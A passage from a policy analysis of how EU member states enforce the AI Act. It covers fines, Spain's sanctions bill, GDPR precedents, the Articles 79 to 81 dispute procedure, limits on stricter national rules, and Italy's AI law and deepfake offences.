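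The lowest level of fines creates a worse problem. Ignoring a request for documents is a minor breach, with a fine of at most 0.5% of turnover. If the documents would prove a forbidden practice, handing them over could lead to a fine of up to 7%, so the company has a good financial reason to withhold them and pay the smaller fine. Inspectors could still enter its premises or test the product, and a court might treat the refusal as suspicious, but the bill would be stronger if the fine for refusing information matched the fine for the breach it might conceal.

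Fines will seldom reach the maximum. An authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated. Under the Spanish bill, a company can avoid a fine for a minor breach by admitting responsibility and fixing the problem in time. The authority then issues a warning, which it does not publish. If a company ignores the order in a final decision, the authority can add repeated penalties, each up to 10% of the original fine, after giving it at least a month to comply.

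However, Spain most likely can't impose any of these fines yet. According to the bill's preamble, only an act of parliament can define offences, grade the penalties and give authorities the power to punish. Lawyers at the AEPD also noted in their opinion on the bill that Spanish law requires upper limits for fines. The government first approved a draft in March 2025, but the bill reached parliament only in June 2026, when it went to committee. AESIA lists inspection and sanctions among its functions and has the staff to look for breaches, but it probably has no legal basis for punishing them until the bill passes. The eventual law can't apply to earlier conduct.

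### Procedure and public bodies

National procedures differ in who decides on the fine, and in whether public bodies can receive one at all.

| Country | Who imposes the fine on a company | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The supervising authority, with a court involved if the company objects | No fines |
| Ireland | An independent adjudicator decides, the regulator adopts the decision, and a court confirms it or hears an appeal | Fines of up to €1 million |
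| Spain (bill) | The supervising authority, subject to appeal | Formal warning and orders to correct the breach, but no fines |

Even a modest fine forces the head of a public agency to explain it to a minister and to journalists, while a warning is easier to ignore. The usual argument for exempting public bodies is that a fine only moves money from one public budget to another, and may leave a hospital or benefit office with less to spend on the people it harmed. This is a fair point about large fines. Spain partly makes up for its exemption by letting the authority order a public body to stop and leave individual officials open to disciplinary action.

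The Spanish bill also gives authorities nine months from opening a case to decide on a minor breach, and eighteen months for a more serious one. If an authority misses the deadline, the case lapses. It can start again if the breach took place within the past year for minor breaches, three years for serious ones or five years for the most serious.

These deadlines protect companies from open-ended investigations, but they could favour a large company that disputes every technical finding. AESIA has only a few engineers and could easily spend most of the eighteen months on tests and counter-tests. The bill reduces this risk by allowing preliminary inquiries before the deadline starts, so a careful authority will do most of its technical work before formally opening a case.

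People who complain would have little control over this process. AESIA would run a single window for complaints and forward each one to the responsible authority within ten working days. The complainant would not become a party to the case, so a woman whose application the CV-ranking tool rejected could start an investigation but would have no right to argue her side in it. Spain's whistleblower law would protect employees who report their own company, and they may be a better source than job applicants, who can't see how a system works.

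### The enforcement record

The Act's staggered start dates largely explain why so little enforcement has been reported. The first bans took effect in February 2025, but the provisions on penalties did not apply until August 2025, and those on market surveillance until August 2026. Between August 2025 and August 2026, authorities could investigate only with the powers they had under national law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* dates the start of enforcement for both the bans and the transparency duties to 2 August 2026.

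By December 2026, national authorities had held their full powers for about four months. If an authority had opened a serious case in August and kept to the Spanish deadline, it would have until February 2028 to decide. The lack of fines this early is therefore weak evidence of how strictly authorities will enforce the Act.

In April 2026, *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (Cullen International, 2026) found a national AI law in only three of the 19 countries it surveyed. A company that used emotion recognition on its workers in 2025 therefore had little reason to expect an AI Act fine in most of the EU.

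Anonymous websites have claimed, without evidence, that authorities imposed fines in early 2026. In October 2026, journalists described the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic as a first enforcement test, as in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). They probably would not have used those words if a national authority had already won a prominent case.

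Authorities have done some informal work. AESIA reported in August 2025 that it was already monitoring the Spanish market for forbidden systems, though it announced no results. Before the bans took effect, the European Data Protection Supervisor wrote to the EU institutions, told them to stop any forbidden practice at once and asked them to report back. The institutions reported no such practices, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because each institution assessed itself and had reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour. The letter may still have helped if it led an institution to drop a system before replying.

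National authorities can likewise get results with a letter or a phone call, and these cases would rarely become public. A lack of published decisions, including fines, could therefore mean that companies comply, that authorities persuade them quietly, or that nobody is checking.

Authorities could check compliance with the transparency duties with fairly little effort. Two officials could try a few hundred chatbots in a couple of weeks and record how many told users they were talking to a machine. Consumer authorities already check websites this way in coordinated "sweeps". The work needs no source code and hardly any technical expertise, so a shortage of engineers is not a good reason to skip it.

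The Act also requires authorities to report to the Commission each year on any prohibited practices they found and what they did about them. Governments must report fines and related court cases. These reports will give the Commission a far better record than press coverage can. Spain plans to go further and publish its penalties within 15 working days of AESIA learning of them, without personal or confidential details. If other countries did the same, outsiders could soon tell which authorities were active.

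### What authorities have done under other laws

National authorities were taking action against AI long before the AI Act, mostly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the airport operator AENA just over €10 million in a case about facial recognition for airline passengers, according to BDO. It imposed the fine under Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to assess the risks before they process personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights.

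Other cases came close to practices that the AI Act now covers. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €700,000) for using AI to analyse the emotions of people who phoned its customer service, and told the bank to stop. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but not on customers, so data protection law was stricter in this case.

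In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using the nationality of people claiming childcare benefits in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in a system that automatically picked out risky applications. Under the German or Spanish approach to the AI Act, a tax office could not receive such a fine.

Data protection authorities can also act fast. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. No AI Act authority has yet shown it can get a major product changed so quickly. The AI Office now supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, but the Italian authority could still use its GDPR powers in the same way.

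Speed doesn't help much against a company that won't cooperate. The Dutch authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building a database of faces from pictures on the internet, a practice the AI Act has since banned as well. Clearview has no office in the EU and dismissed the decision as unenforceable. An AI Act authority would have the same difficulty collecting a fine from such a company, and the Act's higher ceiling of 7% of turnover wouldn't change that.

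National authorities can also use consumer law. In 2025, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek because its chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that it could invent information. The authority later closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but it contains no general duty to warn users of ordinary chatbots about mistakes.

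These cases suggest that several countries have officials who can investigate an AI product, negotiate with its maker and defend a decision in court. But many of them work for data protection authorities, and governments have often given the main AI Act role to other bodies. As Wiewiórowski points out, data protection authorities can also act on systems that are not high-risk. In the next year or two, they will probably remain the more effective regulators of most AI that affects individuals.

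They are less prepared for the technical side of the AI Act. In the AENA case, the AEPD had to decide whether the company had properly assessed the risks before it used the system, which is familiar work for a data protection lawyer. From December 2027, an authority may have to decide whether a hiring tool is accurate enough, whether its training data represent the people it will rank, and whether a recruiter can realistically notice its errors. A lawyer can't settle these questions by reading the file. If an authority starts looking for a statistician only when the first case arrives, it may wait as long as AESIA did.

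## What happens when national authorities disagree?

Under the AI Act, one member state can ban an AI tool while others still allow it. If another member state objects to the ban, the European Commission decides whether the ban is justified, and its decision applies in all 27 member states.

The procedure is in Articles 79 to 81, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, left unchanged. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. For now, authorities can use it against forbidden practices and breaches of the transparency duties, but a transparency breach qualifies only if it also presents a risk, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). For example, a shop chatbot that poses as a human may breach those duties without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights. The procedure will also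 cover high-risk systems, which will probably cause most of the disputes, from December 2027.

### From a national order to an EU decision

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It checks the system against all the Act's requirements and pays particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days, or sooner if a product law sets a shorter deadline.

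If the breach extends beyond one country, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered the company to do. A company that complies must correct the system everywhere in the EU. This can prevent a disagreement between authorities, because customers in every country get the corrected product, whether or not their own authority found a problem.

If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the others, describing the system, the alleged breach, the risk and the company's counterarguments. The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the restriction or ban counts as justified, and on the natural reading of Article 79 every other authority must take similar action in its own market.

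A national authority that does not object within three months is treated as agreeing. To object with any confidence, a small authority would have to examine another country's case in that time, and it will often have more urgent work. A country without a market surveillance authority cannot object at all. An authority with enough staff to open cases could therefore end up setting policy for the whole EU simply because no other authority had time to check its decisions.

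After an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the ban is justified. Article 81 of the AI Act gives it six months from the original notification, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it three months. If the Commission approves the ban, all member states must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it. When the breach results from a flaw in a harmonised standard, the Commission must also start the EU procedure for challenging that standard.

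For forbidden practices, the limits are much shorter: 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

### A tool that Germany bans and Ireland allows

Suppose the CV-ranking tool that marks down career gaps comes from an Irish company, which sells it to employers in Germany and Ireland. The Bundesnetzagentur finds that the company never checked whether its training data would disadvantage mothers. The company replies that the tool measures recent experience, which employers may lawfully consider, and changes nothing. Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission has looked at the same tool and agrees with the company.

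| Step | Time limit | Date in this case | Date for a forbidden practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany orders a correction | None | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |
| The company must comply | 15 working days at most | 22 March | 22 March |
| Germany bans the tool and notifies the others | Without undue delay | 3 April | 3 April |
| Last day for objections | Three months, or 30 days | 3 July | 3 May |
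| Last day for the Commission's decision | Six months, or 60 days | 3 October | 2 June |

German employers lose the tool in April. If Ireland objects in June, Irish employers can use it at least until the Commission decides. The other 25 countries may act in the meantime or wait. Articles 79 and 81 contain no rule for what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. Presumably the German ban would stay in force and the market would stay divided.

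EU lawmakers took this procedure from product safety law. It suits a toy or a lift reasonably well, because laboratories in Dublin and Bonn can test the same product. Software changes faster. If the company replaces the underlying model in July, the Commission may have to decide in October about a version that nobody sells any more. The company could argue that the new version is a different system, and Germany might have to start again.

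The procedure also does not let one authority challenge another's decision not to act. Ireland can object to Germany's ban, but if Ireland had investigated the tool and decided to do nothing, Germany could not use Articles 79 to 81 to challenge that decision. It could only ban the tool in its own market and hope that the ban was extended to other member states. Two authorities could also give companies contradictory advice for years without the question reaching the Commission, as long as neither banned anything.

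### When the provider says its system is not high-risk

Article 80 deals with providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules in Annex III. An authority that doubts an exemption evaluates the system's classification, and does not have to show that the system endangers anyone. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline it chooses, since the 15-day limit does not apply. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine. On its natural reading, the European Commission's *Article 80* also imposes a fine on a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, even if the provider then complies. If the provider does not correct the system, the authority moves to a national ban, and the other authorities can object as before.

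Disputes of this kind could be common. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, the appliedAI Initiative could not clearly classify nearly 40% of the 106 uses of AI it examined. The study predates the final law, so the share may be lower now, but difficult cases remain. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues ask whether an AI agent that trains a company's staff on the job counts as part of a vocational training institution, which would make it high-risk. A German and a Portuguese official could reasonably give different answers.

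Article 80 directs authorities to an EU database in which providers register the systems they have exempted. The 2026 amendment made this database less useful because providers no longer have to enter a short summary of their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. An official in Lisbon who finds a suspicious entry must therefore ask the provider whether the system is sold in Portugal.

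### When a lawful system is still dangerous

A system can meet every requirement and still harm people. For example, software that ranks emergency calls by urgency might pass every test in the relevant standard but give callers with a strong regional accent lower priority, because the standard did not cover accents. Under Article 82, an authority can order the provider to remove such a risk after consulting the fundamental-rights authority concerned. The provider must then correct the system throughout the EU.

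The Commission reviews every order of this kind, even if no country objects, and may propose different measures. This is sensible because the company has followed the law and needs protection from an authority that just dislikes its product. But Article 82 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and does not specify whether other countries must follow it. The article also applies only to high-risk systems. If a system outside that category complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous in an unexpected way, authorities will have to rely on other laws.

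### How data protection law settles disputes

Under the GDPR, by contrast, one lead authority handles the case when a company's use of personal data affects people in several countries. This is normally the authority in the country where the company has its main EU office. It sends the other authorities a draft decision, and they can object before it becomes final. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which every country's authority has a seat, makes a decision that the lead authority must follow.

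The AI Act has no lead authority, and the AI Board cannot settle disputes because, as Marcelin notes, its role is limited to advice and coordination. The Commission settles disputes about AI products, and Article 81 does not require it to ask the Board's opinion. Because the Commission is a political institution, a government that wants to protect a national company can lobby it. Disputes about personal data are instead settled by independent regulators on the data protection board, where the Commission has a seat but no vote.

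The GDPR board can also rule on more kinds of disagreement, including the size of a fine, which national authorities often object to. The AI Act procedure covers only restrictions on a system. If Germany fined the CV-ranking company €10 million and Ireland fined it nothing, Articles 79 to 81 would offer no way to resolve the difference.

Acting alone is normal under the AI Act but exceptional under the GDPR. By 2024, only five countries' authorities had used the GDPR's urgency procedure to take provisional measures without waiting for the lead authority, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). (Italy could stop ChatGPT so quickly in 2023 because OpenAI had no EU office at the time, and therefore no lead authority.)

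### How slow and uneven has GDPR enforcement been?

Cross-border GDPR investigations have often taken years, partly because national procedures differ (McMahon, *New regulation to streamline cross border GDPR enforcement*). New rules, which apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025), will limit a simple case to 12 months and an ordinary case to 15, with up to 12 more months for the most complex ones. Civil rights advocates consider this insufficient, according to heise online's *GDPR*. An authority that misses a deadline can still issue a valid decision, as the recitals of the European Union's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) state.

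The AI Act's six months are short in comparison, but they cover only the last part of a case, after the national authority has finished its investigation and the company has refused to comply.

Formal disputes between data protection authorities have been rare. By November 2023, lead authorities had issued around 1,500 draft decisions. The European Commission counted 289 objections, 35% of them from Germany, and nine binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board. If AI authorities behave similarly, a few large ones will raise most of the objections and only a handful of cases will reach the Commission. Those few can still matter a great deal, since all nine of the board's binding decisions required the lead authority to change its draft, and several led to large fines.

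Countries differ widely in how often their data protection authorities impose corrective measures, such as reprimands, orders or fines. In 2022, the Dutch authority received 13,133 complaints and adopted 17 decisions imposing such measures, or roughly one for every 770 complaints. Spain's received 15,128 complaints and adopted 774 such decisions, or roughly one for every 20. Strictness doesn't explain the whole gap, because the decisions also include cases authorities opened themselves, and an authority may prefer a few large cases to many small ones. But civil society groups also complained of unjustified differences in how countries handle complaints, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)357* (2024).

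The median time to close a complaint also varied, from one month in Denmark to twelve in the slowest country. Ireland, which critics often accuse of being slow with big technology companies, had a median of three months. Most complaints are presumably simple domestic ones, so a short median is weak evidence of how an authority handles a difficult case against a powerful company.

These figures are a good guide to how far national authorities can diverge when they apply the same text. Many of the causes are the same under the AI Act, including unequal budgets, different procedures and a shortage of technical staff. Delays caused by the lead-authority system don't carry over, because the AI Act doesn't have one. Product safety law is the closer legal model, but comparable figures on how evenly countries enforce it are harder to find. Its record might also lead readers to overestimate how evenly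 countries will enforce the AI Act, because inspectors usually agree on how to measure whether a plug overheats, but not yet on how to measure whether a hiring tool is fair.

*EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials already see risks in the countries' different structures, capacities and approaches. They consider single points of contact and stronger EU coordination important, but see no quick solution. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do.

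### Will companies settle under the weakest authority?

Some people fear that AI companies will gradually settle in the countries with the weakest authorities. Other countries might then relax their own supervision to keep companies from leaving, and enforcement across the EU would fall towards the same low level.

The GDPR gives companies some reason to behave this way, because the location of their main EU office determines their lead authority. By the time of the Commission's 2024 report, Ireland had imposed €2.8 billion of the roughly €4.2 billion in GDPR fines, and Luxembourg another €746 million. The largest cases are concentrated in two small countries, but that doesn't show why the companies are there, since low taxes would have attracted many of them anyway.

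Such fines also do not look like the work of authorities that go easy on the companies they host, although the board's binding decisions account for part of the total. Most plausibly, a lead authority is sometimes more lenient than other authorities would like, and a board with binding powers partly corrects this. The gap between the Netherlands and Spain four years after the GDPR took effect suggests that countries had not converged on a common level of enforcement, low or high. But figures for a single year cannot show whether enforcement was declining overall.

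The argument is much weaker for the AI Act, because each market surveillance authority is responsible for its own country's territory. A provider based in a lenient country still answers to the German authority for what it sells in Germany. Leaving the EU does not help either, because the Act applies even if people in the EU only use the system's output, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The only sure way to avoid a strict national authority is to give up customers in that country.

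A provider still benefits in some ways from a lenient home country. Its engineers and servers are often there, so a foreign authority needs local help to search its offices and may struggle to collect a fine. Notified bodies seem the most likely to compete by being lenient, because a provider can choose one anywhere in the EU and will find the less thorough ones. But this affects only systems that need a certificate.

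Authorities are more likely to wait for each other to act than to compete over a case. If a CV-ranking tool is on sale in 20 countries, the authority in each country can investigate it, but each may hope that another will pay for the work. Articles 79 to 81 give them a reason to wait, because a successful case in one country leads to a correction in all of them. The GDPR's lead-authority system is slow, but it makes clear which authority is responsible for a case.

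Waiting does the most damage when the organisation using the system is at fault. A German order can improve the CV-ranking tool in Bulgaria, because the provider has to correct it everywhere. But the order doesn't stop a Bulgarian employer from ignoring the instructions and letting the tool reject people without any human check. Under the Act, only a Bulgarian authority can deal with that employer. A weak authority therefore mainly harms people in its own country, which is a serious problem but different from a fall in protection across the whole EU.

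### Do several authorities learn faster than one?

Supporters of national enforcement expect several authorities trying different methods to discover what works sooner than a single authority would. They also expect sector regulators to understand hospitals, banks or workplaces better than a central office could. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed a related theory in political science, called experimentalist governance, in which local bodies pursue shared goals in their own ways, compare their results and use them to revise the common rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* applies this theory to the AI Act's role in global standard-setting.

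If the idea is right, authorities should adopt one another's successful methods, and national practices should become more similar as they improve. Lasting differences would be evidence against it, because they would mean authorities were not copying the better approach.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this on theoretical grounds. It argues that lawmakers cannot remove all uncertainty from AI rules in advance, and that a moderate amount is useful because companies and regulators work out what a vague requirement means by trying to apply it. Fixing the details too early would stop this process. But the paper also argues that experience with individual systems rarely changes the rules by itself. Somebody, such as the national authorities, the AI Board or the AI Office, has to collect it and pass it on to the Commission. The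 paper presents no data on whether this happens.

The GDPR offers mixed evidence on how well national authorities cooperate. Data protection authorities were clearly willing to talk, sending each other around 12,300 informal requests for help. But they began only five joint operations, involving authorities from seven countries, and blamed differences in national procedures and uncertainty about how such operations should work. National authorities can evidently share lessons, but they do so slowly. By November 2023 their board had turned common experience into 35 guidelines, which companies and authorities found useful but wanted faster and better. Companies and other users also often found them too theoretical and too long.

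Sector knowledge is an advantage in regulating products such as medical devices, but the EU could in principle employ the specialists centrally, so the need for it doesn't show that 27 medicines regulators are better than one. Separate national authorities have a clearer advantage where local conditions differ, as with labour law, school systems or the languages that job applicants write in.

Different methods also burden providers, because a company that sells a tool in ten countries could face ten ways of testing it for discrimination. That burden is easier to justify if the authorities compare their methods and learn from them.

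The law currently requires national authorities to share only part of what they learn. Under Article 79, an authority must report breaches that extend beyond its own country, and any national ban that follows. It does not have to report tests that find nothing wrong. If an Irish authority develops a good test for bias against mothers and the CV-ranking tool passes, the Bundesnetzagentur may never hear about the test. It could then spend months building its own, and neither authority would know whether they disagreed about the tool or had only measured different things.

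## May a country go further than the Act?

A member state generally can't add its own requirements for AI products that the AI Act already covers. It has much more freedom to regulate the people who use those products. For example, after the European Commission objected, Italy dropped a plan to make broadcasters put a national label on AI-generated video. But it can now imprison people who spread harmful deepfakes.

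### Why stricter national rules are usually unlawful

EU lawmakers based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them replace differing national rules so that products can circulate freely. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". So a country that thinks the Act's accuracy rules for hiring tools are too weak can't require a second accuracy test before a tool goes on sale there.

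Even a national rule that only repeats the Act can be unlawful. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, traces this principle to a 1973 judgment of the Court of Justice. National measures must not obstruct the direct effect of an EU regulation or disguise where the rule comes from, and must stay within the discretion the regulation leaves. Agrati worries that officials will tend to apply the national text, because it is closer to hand, even where it conflicts with the EU one.

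Lawyers disagree about how far the Act prevents countries from adding their own rules. *AI Legislation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the Act as maximum harmonisation, which means that countries may require neither more nor less than it does. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, is less certain, because many of the Act's provisions are general and leave countries several choices. The disagreement matters most for subjects that the Act barely covers, such as the minimum age for using a chatbot.

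The exceptions in Article 114 give a country little room to go further than the Act. Once the EU has harmonised a field, a country can introduce a stricter rule only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, the problem is specific to that country, and the Commission approves the rule. A model that helps people build weapons is dangerous everywhere, so a country would struggle to show that the problem is specific to it.

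### Where countries have room

Because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, governments can set their own AI rules for armies and intelligence services, or set none. The Italian Parliament's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), also exempts these services and some police work from its provisions, though they must still respect constitutional rights. The word "exclusively" keeps the Act's exemption narrow. If a spy agency uses a commercial model, the Act doesn't cover that use, but it still covers the model sold to the public. The Court of Justice has also held, in cases about phone data, that a government can't avoid EU law merely by invoking national security.

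The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before release. It is unclear whether lawmakers meant to leave these activities to member states or to keep them unregulated. The answer is important for advanced models because developers may use them internally for months before release.

The Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection when employers use AI. Since 2021, German works councils have been able to bring in an outside expert to assess an employer's AI. Spanish employers have had to tell worker representatives, also since 2021, how algorithms that affect jobs and working conditions reach their decisions. Both rules bind employers, and the exception concerns how employers use AI, so a country would have a weaker legal basis for ordering a vendor to redesign its CV-ranking tool. The exception also mentions only workers,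 so it may not help unsuccessful job applicants.

Governments can also go further than the Act when they buy AI. A ministry can ask for stronger security or more testing than the Act requires, as long as the conditions are proportionate, relate to the contract and don't favour domestic suppliers. But it matters what the ministry asks for. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents an economic model in which a vendor decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The buyer monitors the system after purchase, but monitors it less if changing vendors is expensive, because evidence of a fault is little use to a buyer who can't switch.

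In this model, the vendor meets the buyer's minimum standard for auditability and then stops. A worked example starts with a 60% probability of harm:

| Conditions | Remaining probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Expensive to change vendor, no independent audits | 37% |
| Cheap to change vendor, no independent audits | 27% |
| Cheap to change vendor, with independent audits | 0% |

The percentages follow from assumed values and don't predict what would happen in a real ministry, but the mechanism is plausible. A ministry that asks only for documents will get nothing more, so it would do better to demand the right to test the system and to take its data to a competitor.

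Criminal law, civil liability and police use of biometric identification leave countries the most room, and they have used it in quite different ways.

### The duty to show Brussels a draft

Under Directive (EU) 2015/1535, a government must send the Commission drafts of technical rules for products and online services before adopting them. It must then wait three months, during which the Commission and other member states can comment. If one of them issues a "detailed opinion" that the draft would obstruct the single market, the wait grows to four months for online services and six for most products, and the government must explain how it will respond to the opinion.

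If a government fails to notify a technical rule, national courts must refuse to apply it against a company, under a 1996 judgment of the Court of Justice. Laws that only carry out binding EU rules are exempt from notification, so a government does not have to notify a law that just names its AI Act authorities.

Italy notified its AI bill on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force, and the Commission replied with a detailed opinion in early November. According to Burelli, who worked from a parliamentary record, it concerned two articles:

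- **Labels.** Broadcasts and streams with AI-generated content would have had to show the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI, at the beginning and end. Video platforms would have had to let users declare such content. The Act already requires disclosure, but does not prescribe these letters or where to put them.
- **Data centres.** Public bodies would have had to prefer AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in Italy, which disadvantages suppliers with data centres elsewhere in the EU.

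Hogan Lovells gives a longer list, which includes the bill's own definition of an AI model, limits on AI in the professions, duties to inform patients, the independence of the Italian authorities, and penalties. The Commission most likely objected formally to the two articles and commented less formally on the rest.

Italy conceded most points. Parliament deleted the labelling article and adopted the Act's definition of a model. It also narrowed the duty to inform patients, who now need to be told only that AI is in use. The preference for Italian data centres was weakened, so that public bodies "may" favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy. Agrati still considered this discriminatory and thought infringement proceedings possible. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Italy plans to set up AI coordination committee* that a stricter localisation requirement was dropped in June 2025.

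The procedure worked well here because the Commission stopped a conflicting rule before any broadcaster had to obey it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2026) records that Italy has used the procedure again, to notify draft rules on AI in public administration.

### Italy's law

Most national AI legislation is less ambitious than Italy's. Schrepel's mapping of national AI laws and bills since 2021 shows that more than half apply the AI Act. According to Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), every pending proposal in the countries it surveyed would name authorities, define their powers and set penalties. But a law that applies the Act can also contain extra duties, so neither survey shows how many countries have gone beyond the Act.

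Italy's Law 132/2025 took effect in October 2025. Its Article 3 provides that the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act, but some of its other articles are hard to reconcile with this.

In Italy, professionals such as lawyers and engineers may use AI only to support their work, and human intellectual work must predominate. They must also tell clients in clear and simple language which AI systems they use. A lawyer who has a chatbot draft a contract therefore has to tell the client, although the Act imposes no such duty. The rule is probably lawful, because it regulates the lawyer's relationship with the client, not the chatbot. The article sets no penalty, so professional bodies and courts will have to decide the consequences of a breach.

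Italy's rule for minors is more doubtful. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI technologies. From 14 to 17, they can consent to the use of their own data if the information they are given is easy to find and understand. The GDPR already lets each country choose an age between 13 and 16 below which parents must consent to an online service's use of a child's data. Italy went further by requiring consent for access itself. The article does not explain how a company should check anyone's age.

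Italy's deepfake offence is the clearest use of national power. According to the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), a person commits it by spreading images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI, without the victim's consent, if the material could pass as genuine and the victim suffers unjust harm. The sentence is one to five years. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one if, for example, the victim is incapacitated or the deepfake targets a public authority because of its work. A clearly labelled parody would usually fall outside the offence because it deceives nobody.

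The law also raises sentences for existing crimes committed with AI. Using AI to deceive citizens about their political rights carries two to six years, and using it to manipulate markets carries two to seven. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that unauthorised text and data mining with AI can also be criminal copyright infringement.

A later Italian decree is more relevant to AI safety. Parliament told the government to create offences for failing to adopt AI safety measures when the failure puts lives, public safety or state security in concrete danger. The government sent its draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), to parliament in June 2026, and ministers gave the decree final approval on 4 August. Under the draft, anyone who omitted the technical measures required for a high-risk system could face up to ten years in prison.

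Under the draft, individual managers and engineers could go to prison, a penalty the AI Act doesn't include. But the offence depends on the measures required for high-risk systems, and the Act's rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027. Before then, a prosecutor may struggle to show which measures were compulsory. The draft also covers only high-risk systems, so a lab that carelessly trained a dangerous general-purpose model would probably not commit the offence unless the model became part of such a system.

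The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* raises open questions about whether the law is consistent with EU law. Article 3 should help the government in court, because Italian judges can use it to interpret doubtful articles narrowly. It helps companies less, since they have to decide what to do before any judge rules.

### Deepfakes and children elsewhere

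Denmark took a civil-law approach. In 2025 its government proposed amending copyright law to give everyone the right to stop others from sharing realistic AI imitations of their face, voice or body. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Victims could demand removal and compensation, but offenders would not face prison. Pending bills lapsed with the March 2026 general election, so the proposal had to be reintroduced unless parliament had already passed it.

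Spain has worked on both approaches. A 2025 bill proposed prison sentences for spreading sexual or seriously degrading deepfakes without consent. In January 2026 the government approved a draft civil law that would make it a violation of a person's rights to use an AI-generated version of their image or voice without authorisation.

A separate EU directive, adopted in 2024 to combat violence against women, requires every member state bound by it, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive sets a minimum, so countries may go further.

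The European Parliament and Council specified that the AI Act's own ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes doesn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban doesn't cover a fake speech by a politician or a cloned voice used to ask a grandmother for money, and national criminal law remains the main way to punish the person responsible.

Governments have mostly regulated children's use of chatbots indirectly, through the age at which a child can consent to data processing. Denmark raised this age from 13 to 15 in 2024, and the Spanish bill of 2025 would have raised Spain's from 14 to 16. The age limit applies only when a company relies on consent to process data, and it doesn't control what a chatbot says to a 17-year-old.

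Besides the AI Act, the E-Commerce Directive could also stop a country from going further, for example by setting a minimum age for companion chatbots. Under the directive, an online service is subject mainly to the law of the member state where its provider is established. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria, which had imposed general duties on platforms established in other member states. A Spanish rule for chatbots could therefore bind a Spanish start-up but not a larger competitor in Dublin, even though far more children use the competitor's chatbot.

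### Facial recognition by police

The Act lets countries pass a law to allow live facial recognition in public places within narrow limits, or restrict the technology more than the Act does. The limits depend on whether police identify people live or from recordings.

| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless a national law allows it | Allowed under conditions |
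| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims and missing people; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed crimes punishable by at least four years | A targeted search linked to a crime, a threat of one, or a missing person |
| Approval by a judge or another authority | In advance, or requested within 24 hours in an emergency | In advance or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect |
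| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

In 2025 Sweden's justice ministry proposed a law to let police use live identification. Italy had earlier restricted facial recognition, with a moratorium on cameras that use it in public places from 2021 until at least the end of 2025, but it exempted police. Its new decree also regulates police use of AI. Interior minister Matteo Piantedosi promised that AI would support officers and never replace human decisions, according to Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA. Piantedosi* (2026). The Act's limits on live identification by police do not bind Denmark, because it has an opt-out from EU justice policy.

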